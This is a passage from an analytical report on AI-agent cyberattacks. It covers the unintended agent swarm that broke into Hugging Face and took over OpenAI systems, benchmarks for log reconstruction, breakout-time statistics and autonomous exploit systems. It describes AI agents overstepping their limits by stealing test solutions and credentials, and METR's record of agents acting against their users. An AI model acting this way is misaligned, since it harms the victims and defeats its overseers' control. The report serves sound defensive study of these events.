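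A payload shows what an agent meant to run, but often not whether the script ran or worked. Swarm traces also lacked the agents' private reasoning, and some of the material has not been decoded. The figure of 80,000 therefore doesn't mean that the agents took 80,000 actions against Hugging Face, or that the company missed three-quarters of the attack.

| Reconstruction | Main evidence | What it shows best | Main gaps |
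|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 17,613 actions from the launchpad, matched to its own logs | What happened on the victim's systems | The agents' reasoning, their messages, and actions outside the recovered logs |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Why the agents acted and how they worked together | Exact times, and the full damage at Hugging Face |
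| Swarm traces | Over 80,000 payloads from public links | Which scripts the agents prepared | Whether the scripts worked, and why the agents wrote them |

### One agent, one weekend

The records agree on the general course of the attack. Hugging Face's count of actions, taken from the launchpad, and the message board traffic, taken from OpenAI's systems, both peaked on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI also reports that Hugging Face's investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. These matches, and the stolen credentials that both companies found, are strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

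The logs and the transcripts suggest different motives. Hugging Face's logs show agents taking datasets that held solutions to the test, while the transcripts also contain the agents' reasoning. If investigators had only the logs, as in an ordinary intrusion, they would probably have concluded that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions.

The number of agents took longer to correct. On 16 July, Hugging Face described the attacker as an "autonomous AI agent system". Its 27 July timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, still refers to "an autonomous AI agent" running on a combination of OpenAI models. Wijk and colleagues gave the figure of about 700 agents a month later.

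According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the attacker kept reappearing in new, short-lived environments under new identities and rebuilding its position. The mistake is understandable, because an agent that returned with its own notes would leave much the same traces as a new agent that had read someone else's. Confusing the two would also distort any estimate of how fast each agent worked.

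The phrase "over a weekend" needed less correction. Hugging Face used it to describe the attacker's spread through its internal clusters, and most of that spread happened on Saturday and Sunday. The phrase became misleading only when people applied it to the whole attack, which ran from Thursday to Monday.

Hugging Face also didn't know at first whose model it was dealing with. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the first disclosure as the victim's view and says OpenAI added the missing part on 21 July. Faster log analysis at Hugging Face might not have supplied that part, because the evidence was on another company's machines.

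### Tests on attacks with known answers

Researchers can measure how often AI models make mistakes when reconstructing an attack by giving them logs of attacks whose steps are already known. The Hugging Face attack isn't suitable for this because nobody knows all of its steps.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), an early test, turns security logs into graphs that link the pieces of evidence in an incident. Each question gives the model one point on a graph as background and asks it to find another. This tests whether a model can follow the evidence to a single fact. Such answers are easier to score than a reconstruction of the whole attack, but the test leaves out much of the work of reconstruction.

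*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could reconstruct a whole attack from its logs. Its 69 cases came from 23 sets of logs, each presented in a clean version, a raw version and one with added distractions. The model had to search the records, list the attacker's steps in order and cite evidence for each. The best of six set-ups got only 39.6% of the 849 steps right. For a step to count as right, the model had to find the evidence, use it fully and put the step in the correct place.

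Weaker models often found a relevant record and then left it out of their answer. Llama 4 Scout found 72% of the relevant evidence but cited only 34% of it in its steps. GPT-5.5 found 85% and cited 62%, while GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, found less (67%) but cited nearly as much (60%). Stronger models more often got the order of the steps wrong.

Raw logs mainly made evidence harder to find. On attacks of 16 steps or more, GLM-5.2 found evidence for 78% of the steps in the clean records and 52% in the raw logs. Longer reasoning increased its raw-log figure to 77%. GPT-5.5 found evidence for 94% of the steps in the clean records and 72% in the raw logs.

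These scores may understate what a well-equipped investigation can do, because each model had only 15 rounds of searching and checking. But giving GLM-5.2 up to 25 rounds did not reliably help. It found more evidence, but the order of the steps became less stable. A better working method did help in a trial on 12 cases, where Liu and colleagues had the model keep a running draft of the attack and check each step against its evidence. The share of relevant records that the model found but left out fell from 31% to 5%.

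Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CyberClear*, tested several AI systems on 450 cases, 132 of them attacks with more than one step. Another model compared each answer with a reference version and scored it from 0 to 1. The best score on each measure was:

| What the score covers | Best score |
|---|---|
| Individual steps | 0.89 |
| Steps in a longer attack, ignoring their order | 0.77 |
| The same steps with their order and causes | 0.65 |
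| Accounts, programs, files and the connections between them | 0.61 |

These scores give partial credit, so 0.65 doesn't mean a system got 65% of attacks right, and it isn't comparable with DiagChain's 39.6%. Models also wrote the reference versions, which security experts then reviewed, so similarities between models could raise the scores a little.

In a typical error from *CyberClear*, one AI system misreported how four programs were connected. The first program had started the second, which then started the two others. The system reported that the first had directly started one of those two, which had then led to the other. It named real programs but got both causal links wrong, so a responder who believed the report might look for the intruder in the wrong place.

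Errors like this add up in a long attack. If a reader gets each link right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting all 20 links in a chain right. Most of the test attacks are tiny compared with Hugging Face's 6,280 clusters. However, a company that knows its own systems can check the important links by hand, while the models in these tests could not ask anyone to check.

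*SecRespond* (2026) is closer to a responder's real job. The agent gets the alerts and a copy of the disk from one of ten compromised machines, and must write both an account of the attack and a repair plan. If the agent gets a link in the attack wrong, a plan based on it could leave the intruder's way in open.

### Faster answers, but after the theft

Hugging Face says that AI helped it "match the adversary's speed". In one sense it was faster, since it analysed in hours what the agents had done over four and a half days. But analysing the logs quickly afterwards can't make up for the agents' long head start.

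In a hypothetical attack, an intruder steals data 10 hours after breaking in, and the company notices the attack after 60 hours. If people then need 72 hours to reconstruct the attack, the company understands it 132 hours after the break-in. If an AI system needs only 6 hours, the company understands it after 66 hours. This halves the total time but doesn't prevent the theft, which happened before the company noticed the attack.

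Reconstructing the attack faster can prevent further damage. In the 66 hours saved, the intruder might otherwise use a stolen password that nobody has yet identified, or return through a hidden way in. The fourfold increase in the secrets Hugging Face found is therefore probably more valuable than the detailed chronology, at least in the first days.

A company can also reduce how much of the attack it needs to reconstruct. Lee, who notes that he co-wrote the post-mortem recommending this, argues that rebuilding systems from clean copies is better than relying on an attack path that may be partly invented. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised clusters and, according to ZenML, replaced credentials even for clusters that the agents had not entered. This is expensive, and investigators must still find the original flaw, or the rebuilt system will have it too. But they don't have to explain all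 17,613 actions before rebuilding.

The larger gain would come from doing the analysis while the attack is still going on. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to control across several clusters, so an analysis that takes a few hours could have finished in that time. Hugging Face's AI system for sorting alerts linked the warning signs, but it underrated their seriousness and did not alert the staff on call. Letting such a system shut things down by itself would save more time, but given the false links in *CyberClear*, it would sometimes shut down the wrong things.

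Companies can detect an intruder sooner by planting decoy credentials. If someone uses a fake password that no employee has reason to know, the company can respond at once without reconstructing how the intruder found it. Lee recommends using decoys widely because agents can't easily tell them from real credentials.

Log analysis that takes hours can't stop a very fast theft. The attacker Sysdig described copied a database 69 minutes after breaking in, so the analysis would have finished too late even if it had started at the first command.

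## Industry-wide figures on attack speed

A single theft in 69 minutes doesn't show how fast attackers usually work, so people turn to yearly reviews in which security companies pool all the intrusions they have seen. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks present their latest figures as evidence that AI is speeding up attacks, while Mandiant is more cautious.

### Which clocks shortened

CrowdStrike (2026), which tracks more than 280 named groups, reports breakout time for criminal intrusions. Palo Alto Networks measures time to exfiltration in a sample of more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries between October 2024 and September 2025 (KBI.Media, *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, 2026). Mandiant covers the targeted attacks its consultants investigated in 2025.

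| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, average | about 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes (2025) | Shorter |
| Time to exfiltration, fastest quarter of cases | 285 minutes (the year before) | 72 minutes (year to September 2025) | Shorter |
| Hand-off between criminal groups, median | over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) | Shorter |
| Dwell time, median | 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) | Longer |

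The 48-minute figure comes from CrowdStrike's statement that attackers were 65% faster in 2025, since 29 minutes × 1.65 is about 48 minutes. This increase in speed means the time fell by about 40%.

The time before one group hands its access to another fell the most, but few intrusions involve a hand-off. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

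It is also easy to read too much into the 72-minute figure, because a small change in the cases can change this kind of figure a lot. For example, if 20 of 100 thefts take one hour and the other 80 take at least five, the fastest quarter finishes within about five hours. If one-hour thefts replace ten of the slow ones the next year, the fastest quarter finishes within one hour, even though the other 90 cases are unchanged.

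Dwell time rose in 2025 but was still far below its 2015 median of 146 days, according to a summary of Kutscher's report. Extortion probably explains part of the long-term fall. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker, so dwell time can fall when more criminals demand ransoms, even if defenders get no better at finding them. In 2025, by contrast, dwell time rose while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41% of the groups Mandiant observed and espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%.

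These reviews contain very little evidence about agents. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before Palo Alto Networks' sample ends and three and a half months before the other two samples end. Attackers were already asking chatbots for scripts and deceptive emails, but an agent could have chosen the commands in only a few of the intrusions behind these figures. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

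### Breakout time since 2017

CrowdStrike's published breakout times go back far enough to show attack speeds before chatbots. CrowdStrike defined the measure in its review of 2017, and TechTarget reports the average for 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021) gives the figures for 2019 and 2020, and a CrowdStrike (2021) press release covers the year to June 2021.

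| Period | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes |
| 2019 | about 9 hours |
| 2020 | 4 hours 28 minutes |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| 2024 | about 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

The average fell by about 511 minutes between 2019 and 2025, and 448 minutes of that fall (88%) happened by June 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But 2019 is the slowest year in the table. Measured from 2017 instead, the average fell by only 26 minutes up to June 2021 and by 63 minutes afterwards.

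The figures also cover different sets of intrusions. The 2018 average includes every kind of attacker, while the 2025 average covers only criminals. The average for 2020 is almost three times the average for the year to June 2021, even though the two periods overlap by six months. Attackers may have sped up a great deal in early 2021, but a different selection of cases probably explains part of the gap.

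The years since 2021 are a better guide to AI's possible role. Between the year ending June 2021 and 2024, the average fell by about 17% a year. At that rate it would have reached about 40 minutes in 2025, but it fell to 29. Something may have sped criminals up that year, although a single unusual year could also be due to chance or a change in the sample.

The record breakout time of 27 seconds adds little evidence that AI agents make attacks faster. A company that observes more intrusions each year will tend to see faster records even if attackers' typical speed stays the same, and a prepared script can easily reach a second machine in that time. TechTarget (2021) reports that intruders broke out in under 30 minutes in 36% of the cases in CrowdStrike's sample in the year to June 2021, so fast breakouts aren't new either.

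### What else lowers an average

CrowdStrike's main evidence for AI's influence is an 89% rise in the number of operations by "AI-enabled adversaries", meaning groups that use AI somewhere in their work. The figure doesn't measure how quickly those groups broke out or their share of all intrusions.

That share matters because a few fast attackers can't move an average far. Suppose every attacker who used AI in 2025 broke out instantly and everyone else still took 48 minutes on average. AI would have to be involved in 40% of intrusions to bring the overall average down to 29 minutes, and in more if those attackers took any time at all. A share that large is implausible for agents in 2025, but less so for lighter uses of AI, such as getting a chatbot to write a script, which leave few traces.

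Several other changes could lower the average without any AI:

| Cause | How it lowers the average | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | Attackers run a prepared program instead of typing commands | The tools used in each intrusion |
| Stolen credentials | An intruder with a valid password can skip some steps | Separate times for each way in |
| Trade in access | One group prepares the network for the next | The first action of each group |
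| Better detection | Defenders remove slow intruders before they break out | Intrusions stopped before breakout |
| A different mix of clients or attackers | More cases involve groups that were always fast | Times for the same groups each year |
| AI agents | Attackers spend less time on decisions and pauses | Calls to AI models, matched to the commands |

Better detection can lower the average breakout time even when attackers are no faster. For example, if three intruders would break out after 10, 30 and 120 minutes, the average is 53 minutes. If defenders learn to remove any intruder within an hour, the slowest one never breaks out, and the average for the other two is 20 minutes.

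The mix of attackers can matter just as much. In CrowdStrike's 2018 data, Russian state groups broke out in under 19 minutes on average, compared with more than four and a half hours for all attackers. If the fast groups had hit a few more victims, that year's overall average would have been considerably lower.

Trade in access to compromised systems has grown. Kutscher reports that attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of ransomware operations in 2025, twice the share in 2024.

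The most useful study would follow the same criminal groups before and after they adopted agents, and compare them with similar groups that had not. Investigators would need to identify the agents from evidence other than speed, such as an AI provider's records, and publish the full range of attack times for each method of entry. CrowdStrike, Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks probably hold much of this information in their case files, but AI companies would have to supply the provider records.

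### From disclosure to attack

AI could also speed up the work before an intrusion. When a software maker releases a patch for a flaw, attackers can study the patch to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Language models are good at analyzing patches this way.

Mandiant's mean time to exploit of minus seven days is poor evidence that AI agents speed up attacks by studying repairs. An attacker can't study a repair that doesn't exist yet, so studying repairs faster can bring the time close to zero but never below it. The negative mean must come from zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a repair is available. If attackers use one flaw 60 days before its repair and three others 10, 10 and 12 days after theirs, the mean is minus seven days, even though three of the four attacks came after a repair.

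Other figures measure from a later point, the release of proof-of-concept code, which is a working demonstration of an attack. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Chinese-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of such a release. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), 88% of the attacks on flaws in CrowdStrike's review began within 48 hours of the code's release. An attacker who can copy working code may not need AI, and the flaw may have been public for weeks before the code was released.

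AI may also be making the release date of the first published demonstration a less meaningful starting point for measuring attack speed, because that demonstration could now be a fake. In *Google claims it's seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Maxam (2026) reports that hundreds of demonstrations that did not work, probably written by AI, appeared after repairs to the programming language PHP in October.

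Two cases from 2026 show how hard it is to infer from an attack's timing whether AI was used. In August, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before the company had disclosed them. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers used language models to build working attacks within a day of the disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, a criminal campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and investigators believe its attack code also came from language models. In one network, the attacker went from initial access to administrator rights over the whole domain within minutes.

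The other case, reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that was discovered by an AI agent working for defenders. Attackers were using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Markovic mentions no use of AI by these attackers, yet they were as quick as those in the PaperCut campaign.

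### Google's count of exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 127 flaws that attackers used in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from 10.6 a month to 17.6. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11.

Google attributed the rise to rapid attacks on serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", according to Greig (2026) in The Record. The monthly averages only partly support this, because zero-days account for about three of the seven additional flaws a month and already-disclosed flaws for the other four. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 132 zero-days, compared with Google Cloud's totals of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

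August 2026 may have been exceptional, since Maxam reports 22 zero-days that month, which would leave an average of about 9.4 a month for the other seven months. But the article labels its monthly chart as showing all exploited flaws, so the 22 may include some that were already public.

Other counts rose less or fell. Zero Day Clock, a public website that combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, lists 852 for 2025 and 674 for the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average therefore rose about 19%, compared with 67% in Google's count. The site's dates show when a catalogue listed each flaw, not when attacks began. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) counted 73 flaws that companies should repair first, 14% fewer than in July.

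The number of published flaws also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, partly because AI finds them and partly because more organisations can now register them. Attackers used only 0.23% of those published in 2026.

Google's evidence that AI helped attackers use these flaws is mostly indirect. Its researchers call it "possible" that criminals find it easier to use language models on published fixes than to look for new flaws. The public records have no standard label for AI involvement, and such a label would identify who found a flaw rather than who attacked it. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day attack code that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google may have stopped that attacker before the planned mass attack, so even this case may have added little to the toll.

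### The exposed server

Google Threat Intelligence Group provided much more direct evidence on 16 November, when it described an attacker's server that anyone on the internet could open. The server held a system named exploit_agent, connected to several language models. According to Riley, the system continuously analysed fixes to popular web software, wrote attacks on the flaws it inferred from them and launched those attacks without a person's approval. Two months earlier, Google had reported that it had not seen a fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets.

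The same server held data from victims, so the operator had evidently broken into some organisations, though not necessarily with exploit_agent. The choice of victims suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A Russian comment on setting up the system included an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like a chatbot's advice to its user.

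The server leaves little doubt that the attacker used AI, but it is weak evidence on speed. Google has not published how long the system took to go from a repair to a working attack, or how often its attacks worked. Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that the company also did not disclose how many organisations were breached.

Maxam's headline is too broad in calling this the first fully autonomous cyberattack. Separate scripts handled the later steps, such as mapping the victim's network and guessing passwords, and the reports don't show that the models controlled those scripts. Self-spreading programs had also been attacking computers without supervision for decades.

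The discovery doesn't explain the monthly flaw counts either. Exploit_agent worked from published patches, so it would not normally add to the number of zero-days. The counts also record each flaw only once. If the system used one flaw to break into a thousand websites, the count would rise by one at most, and not at all if another attacker had used the flaw first. A dated count of victims would be a better measure of the effect of such systems.

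### The dispute over "machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects the idea that AI has brought a new kind of speed to cyberattacks. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, published in September 2026, he argues that language models are a slow form of automation compared with earlier worms. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988, and SQL Slammer doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds in 2003.

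Hutchins accepts that people still do most of the work between first access and control of a company's network, and that this stage is getting faster. But he thinks a fairly simple script could automate it in most networks, and that criminals haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough. He cites CrowdStrike's chart of falling breakout times as evidence that the trend began before ChatGPT.

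Unit 42 takes nearly the opposite view. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Unit 42's head, Sam Rubin, called AI a "generational shift" and said organisations were badly equipped to detect and respond to such attacks in time. His main example was the ten-hour intrusion, which he estimated would once have taken at least ten days. This agrees with Unit 42's published estimate of two weeks if he meant working days. The FBI has issued similar warnings, citing AI-driven thefts that took under three hours.

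The yearly figures support Hutchins's account of earlier years. Breakout times were falling before attackers had chatbots, and the 2025 averages include too few attacks using agents to show their effect. But the fall was less steady than he suggests, because it sped up in 2025. His evidence also ends before agents became more common. He described AI-automated attacks as extremely rare, but by late November Microsoft had listed six groups using ARTEX alone. That is still few compared with the 280 groups CrowdStrike tracks.

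One of Hutchins's arguments, that cost will deter criminals from using agents, is already out of date. He calculated that each successful attack by Mythos Preview on AISI's practice network would cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several people. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra completed its attack on a better-defended network in every run, at a median cost of $168. However, neither network had people responding to the attack.

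Unit 42's claim that defenders are too slow also fits the figures, but this was true before agents arrived. Mandiant reports that intruders go unnoticed for a median of two weeks, while the average criminal moves beyond the first compromised machine in half an hour. If a company needs two weeks to notice a theft, it makes no difference whether the theft took three hours or 30 minutes. A company that can remove an intruder within an hour would stop the three-hour theft but not the 30-minute one. Agents therefore threaten the best-defended companies' advantage more than they raise the risk for everyone else. Mandiant's data offers some hope, since victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% the year before.

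Security companies increasingly sell AI agents that assess alerts, arguing that people can't keep up. Hutchins replies that the longest delays often come afterwards, while a company decides what to shut down. If that decision takes 30 minutes, an average intruder will already have moved to other systems, however quickly an AI agent read the alert.

This argument holds for the average intruder but not for every intruder. If a company takes 20 minutes to assess an alert and 30 to act on it, an AI system that made the assessment instant would cut the total from 50 minutes to 30. The company could then stop an intruder who takes 40 minutes to break out. Hutchins concedes that faster assessment would lower attackers' success rate, provided it stayed accurate.

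He would rather software isolate a machine automatically as soon as it detects an obvious attack, such as an attempt to copy stored passwords. Most security products can already do this without a language model. He also recommends measures that work at any speed, such as storing passwords where an intruder can't read them and preventing most office computers from connecting to one another. This is sensible advice for a company facing agents, because they can't use passwords they can't read.

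Automatic isolation works best for alerts that are almost never false. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may look like an employee, and a rule that locked out every unusual log-in would also lock out people who were travelling or working late. Telling these cases apart takes judgement, so an AI system could save the most time here, though its mistakes would also do the most harm.

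## What public reports leave out

Almost everything known about how fast agents attack real organisations comes from cases that someone chose to publish, and the people who choose have reasons to prefer some cases over others.

### Who publishes, and why

Security companies publish the most and have the evidence, but they also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the company's findings on attackers together with a product, Google AI Threat Defense. Jones's *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, which sells incident response, warned in December that security teams would need structural changes to handle the workload. A commercial interest doesn't make a finding false, and it doesn't always lead to alarm. Expel, which also sells protection,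 plays down another security company's discovery in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

When an AI company publishes a misuse case, it shows that it is watching its customers and advertises how capable its models are, but it also admits that its safeguards failed. Victims may publish because the law or their customers require it, and they probably find it less embarrassing to report an unprecedented AI attacker than an unpatched server. Police want to warn other targets and encourage victims to come forward, but a detailed timeline could harm an investigation.

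Disclosures also cluster in time. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes other AI companies reporting their own incidents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The number of reports can therefore rise because companies have become more willing to disclose incidents, even if the number of incidents stays the same.

### The cases that never appear

Suppose an operator sends an agent against ten companies. It breaks into four of them in two hours each and spends ten hours failing at each of the other six. The agent ran for 68 hours in total, or 17 hours per success, but if only the break-ins become public, it will seem to need two. Human attackers' failures also go unreported, so how this skews a comparison with people depends on who fails more often and how long the failures take.

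| Missing cases | Why they stay out of the record | Agents' apparent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks | There is no theft to investigate | Too high |
| Slow or routine attacks by agents | They make dull reading | Too high |
| Undetected attacks | Nobody knows about them | Either way |
| Victims who stay silent | They fear lawsuits, lost customers or further attacks | Unknown |
| Attacks in which AI left no trace | Investigators attribute them to people | Either way |

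Undetected attacks could bias the record in either direction, because both slow intrusions and thefts that take only minutes can escape notice. When nothing in a detected attack shows that an agent was involved, its time is counted as a human attacker's. If investigators recognise agents partly by their speed, they will mistake slow agents for people, and the agents they do identify will look faster. If they mistake a fast agent for a person running a script, human attackers will look faster and the agents' apparent advantage will shrink.

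The two gaps with the most predictable effects both make agents look faster than they are. Nobody can estimate the total bias without knowing how many cases are missing.

### A count with no denominator

The most useful missing number is the share of investigated intrusions in which an AI agent acted. No security company, AI company or government appears to have published this figure.

The nearest substitute is a public list that the security writer Daniel Miessler launched in November. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, explains that it covers attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. By 17 November, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289:

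| Part played by AI | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Ran the attack on its own | 25 |
| Semi-autonomous | 67 |
| Assisted a person | 197 |

The first two groups made up 13 of the 80 incidents in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026 so far. This suggests that AI is doing more of the work in reported AI-related attacks. The list can't be used to estimate how common those attacks are, because it leaves out every attack without AI. It also includes deepfake phone calls and romance scams, which aren't intrusions. According to the site, it counts published reports, "which is not the same as what happened". The evidence for AI use is graded "confirmed" in 146 cases, but for 201 of the 289, only one organisation has published its own account.

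Sophos's yearly review does give its total number of cases, 661. Its responders verified generative AI use in one of them, a deepfake video, and verified no use of agents. If the cases were a fair sample of attacks and the responders could recognise every agent, the share of attacks using agents was probably below 0.5%. If they could recognise only one agent in ten, the share could have been as high as about 4.5%. Most of the known agent attacks happened after these cases, so neither figure describes late 2026.

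Without a measured share, people rely on impressions. In April 2026, Google's Sandra Joyce said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). ITPro quotes her colleague John Hultquist as saying "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". The statements are compatible because "some capacity" includes minor uses, such as asking a chatbot to correct an email.

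By November, Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, described response firms with no capacity left for companies hit by AI-enabled attacks. The shortage is a sign of growth, but it doesn't show what share of the firms' work involves agents.

Growth rates have the same limitation. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. That could mean a rise from 1% of attacks to 2%, or from 20% to 40%.

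### Five "firsts" in a year

Between November 2025 and November 2026, companies announced at least five attacks as the first of their kind:

| Announced | Case | Claimed as the first | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | AI-orchestrated espionage campaign | Most of the technical work | Chose targets and data, approved break-ins |
| May 2026 | A planned mass attack (Google) | Zero-day attack code developed with AI | Helped to find the flaw and write the code | Planned the attack |
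| July 2026 | JADEPUFFER (Sysdig) | "Agentic ransomware" | Everything from the break-in to the ransom note | Chose the victim, set up the servers, found the first credentials |
| August 2026 | Taiwan's government (Dream) | End-to-end autonomous attack on a government | Mapped networks, tried to break in, changed tactics | Assembled the system; later role unclear |
| November 2026 | exploit_agent (Google) | Finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved | Studied patches, wrote and launched attacks | Set up the system; role in later steps unclear |

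All five can be true because each claims something different. AI helped make a tool in the May case, while in the November 2026 case it also decided when to use one. The headlines tend to leave out these distinctions.

Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Sysdig's description of "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) turned this into "fully autonomous", but ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Sysdig's clarification that a person had organised the attack. "Complete" also overstates what the agent did. It encrypted the victim's database with a random key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even after paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note also appears to be one often used as an example in explanatory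 texts, so the attacker might never have received the money.

The Taiwanese case has better evidence of sustained, parallel work. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026) reports that up to eight agents worked at once during a four-day campaign in July. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, an Israeli security company, learned this from an archive of 1,395 files it found online. Such an archive can reveal the attackers' system in detail but may leave out instructions the operators gave elsewhere.

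Otto's (2026) article on exploit_agent, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, begins by describing an attack with no human involved at any stage. But the Google sentence it quotes covers only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", not the later steps.

"Autonomous" can even describe agents that people are supervising. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, calls hackers "AI agent babysitters" in the same sentence that says models attack sites "autonomously". Under a stricter definition, an attack is autonomous only if nobody directed it. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that definition better than any of the five, though nobody had meant to launch it.

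### PromptLock and other misreadings

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, but the program came from a university study, not an attack. The program, PromptLock, used a language model to write parts of its own code. ESET said that it looked like a proof of concept and that the company had not seen anyone use it. Researchers at New York University then recognised PromptLock as theirs. They had uploaded it to a public malware-checking service while testing it for their study.

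MalwareTech recalls that news sites and security companies discussed PromptLock for weeks, and that no attacker ever used it. ESET's first announcement included a caution, but the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware" was easier to repeat. An analyst who has only a program's file can't always tell whether a criminal or a researcher wrote it, so a report should state whether anyone has seen the program attack a real victim.

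Retellings can also exaggerate an attack's speed. ITPro reports that the JADEPUFFER agent went from a failed log-in to a working fix in 31 seconds. That is the time it took to correct one mistake, and the attack had many other steps. Yet in the same article, Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, concludes that the window between the first warning and serious damage is "now measured in seconds, not hours".

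The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, but those actions span four and a half days. Two and a half days is how long the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems. The mistake raises the apparent pace from one action every 22 seconds to one every 12.

Unit 42's 25-minute ransomware demonstration could easily mislead in a similar way, since it sounds like a real attack without the word "simulated". There is no clear example of a prominent outlet doing this. Guesses have been a bigger problem, such as the guess that the GTG-1002 campaign compressed months of work into 48 hours.

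### The case for incomplete reports

Some of these gaps are reasonable. A victim may talk to investigators only if they promise not to name it, and an exact description of its network could help another intruder. Investigators also have to keep quiet about flaws that other companies have not yet fixed. In the May case, Google withheld the name of the affected software, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*.

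Early warning is useful even when the evidence is incomplete, because defenders need to know which flaw to repair, and who wrote the attack code matters much less. Google believes that finding the May attack code early may have prevented its use on a large scale. A company that waited to establish exactly how much of the code came from AI might have published its warning after the attack.

This argument works better for warnings than for claims about speed, because delaying a warning to repair a flaw today until someone has measured a human baseline would defeat its purpose, while a claim that AI is 50 times faster is usually not so urgent. Most of the details needed to check a speed claim, such as the length of each pause, also reveal little about the victim and wouldn't help an attacker.

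### Independent investigations

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, wants AI companies to log serious incidents involving their agents and open the worst ones to independent investigation. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder lists the access METR thinks investigators need, and METR's own work at OpenAI, which began a few days after the proposal, fell well short of it:

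| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a small part of the activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Answers from staff to their questions |
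| Searches of the training data | Earlier incidents from training were out of scope |

OpenAI and the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, worked from a list of seven questions. The investigators took no payment but accepted the free computing credit they used for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

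The investigators also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings, many of which are unflattering to OpenAI. But an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for access to the next incident isn't fully independent. The terms of the investigation also excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, so the investigators could not check how long the whole episode lasted.

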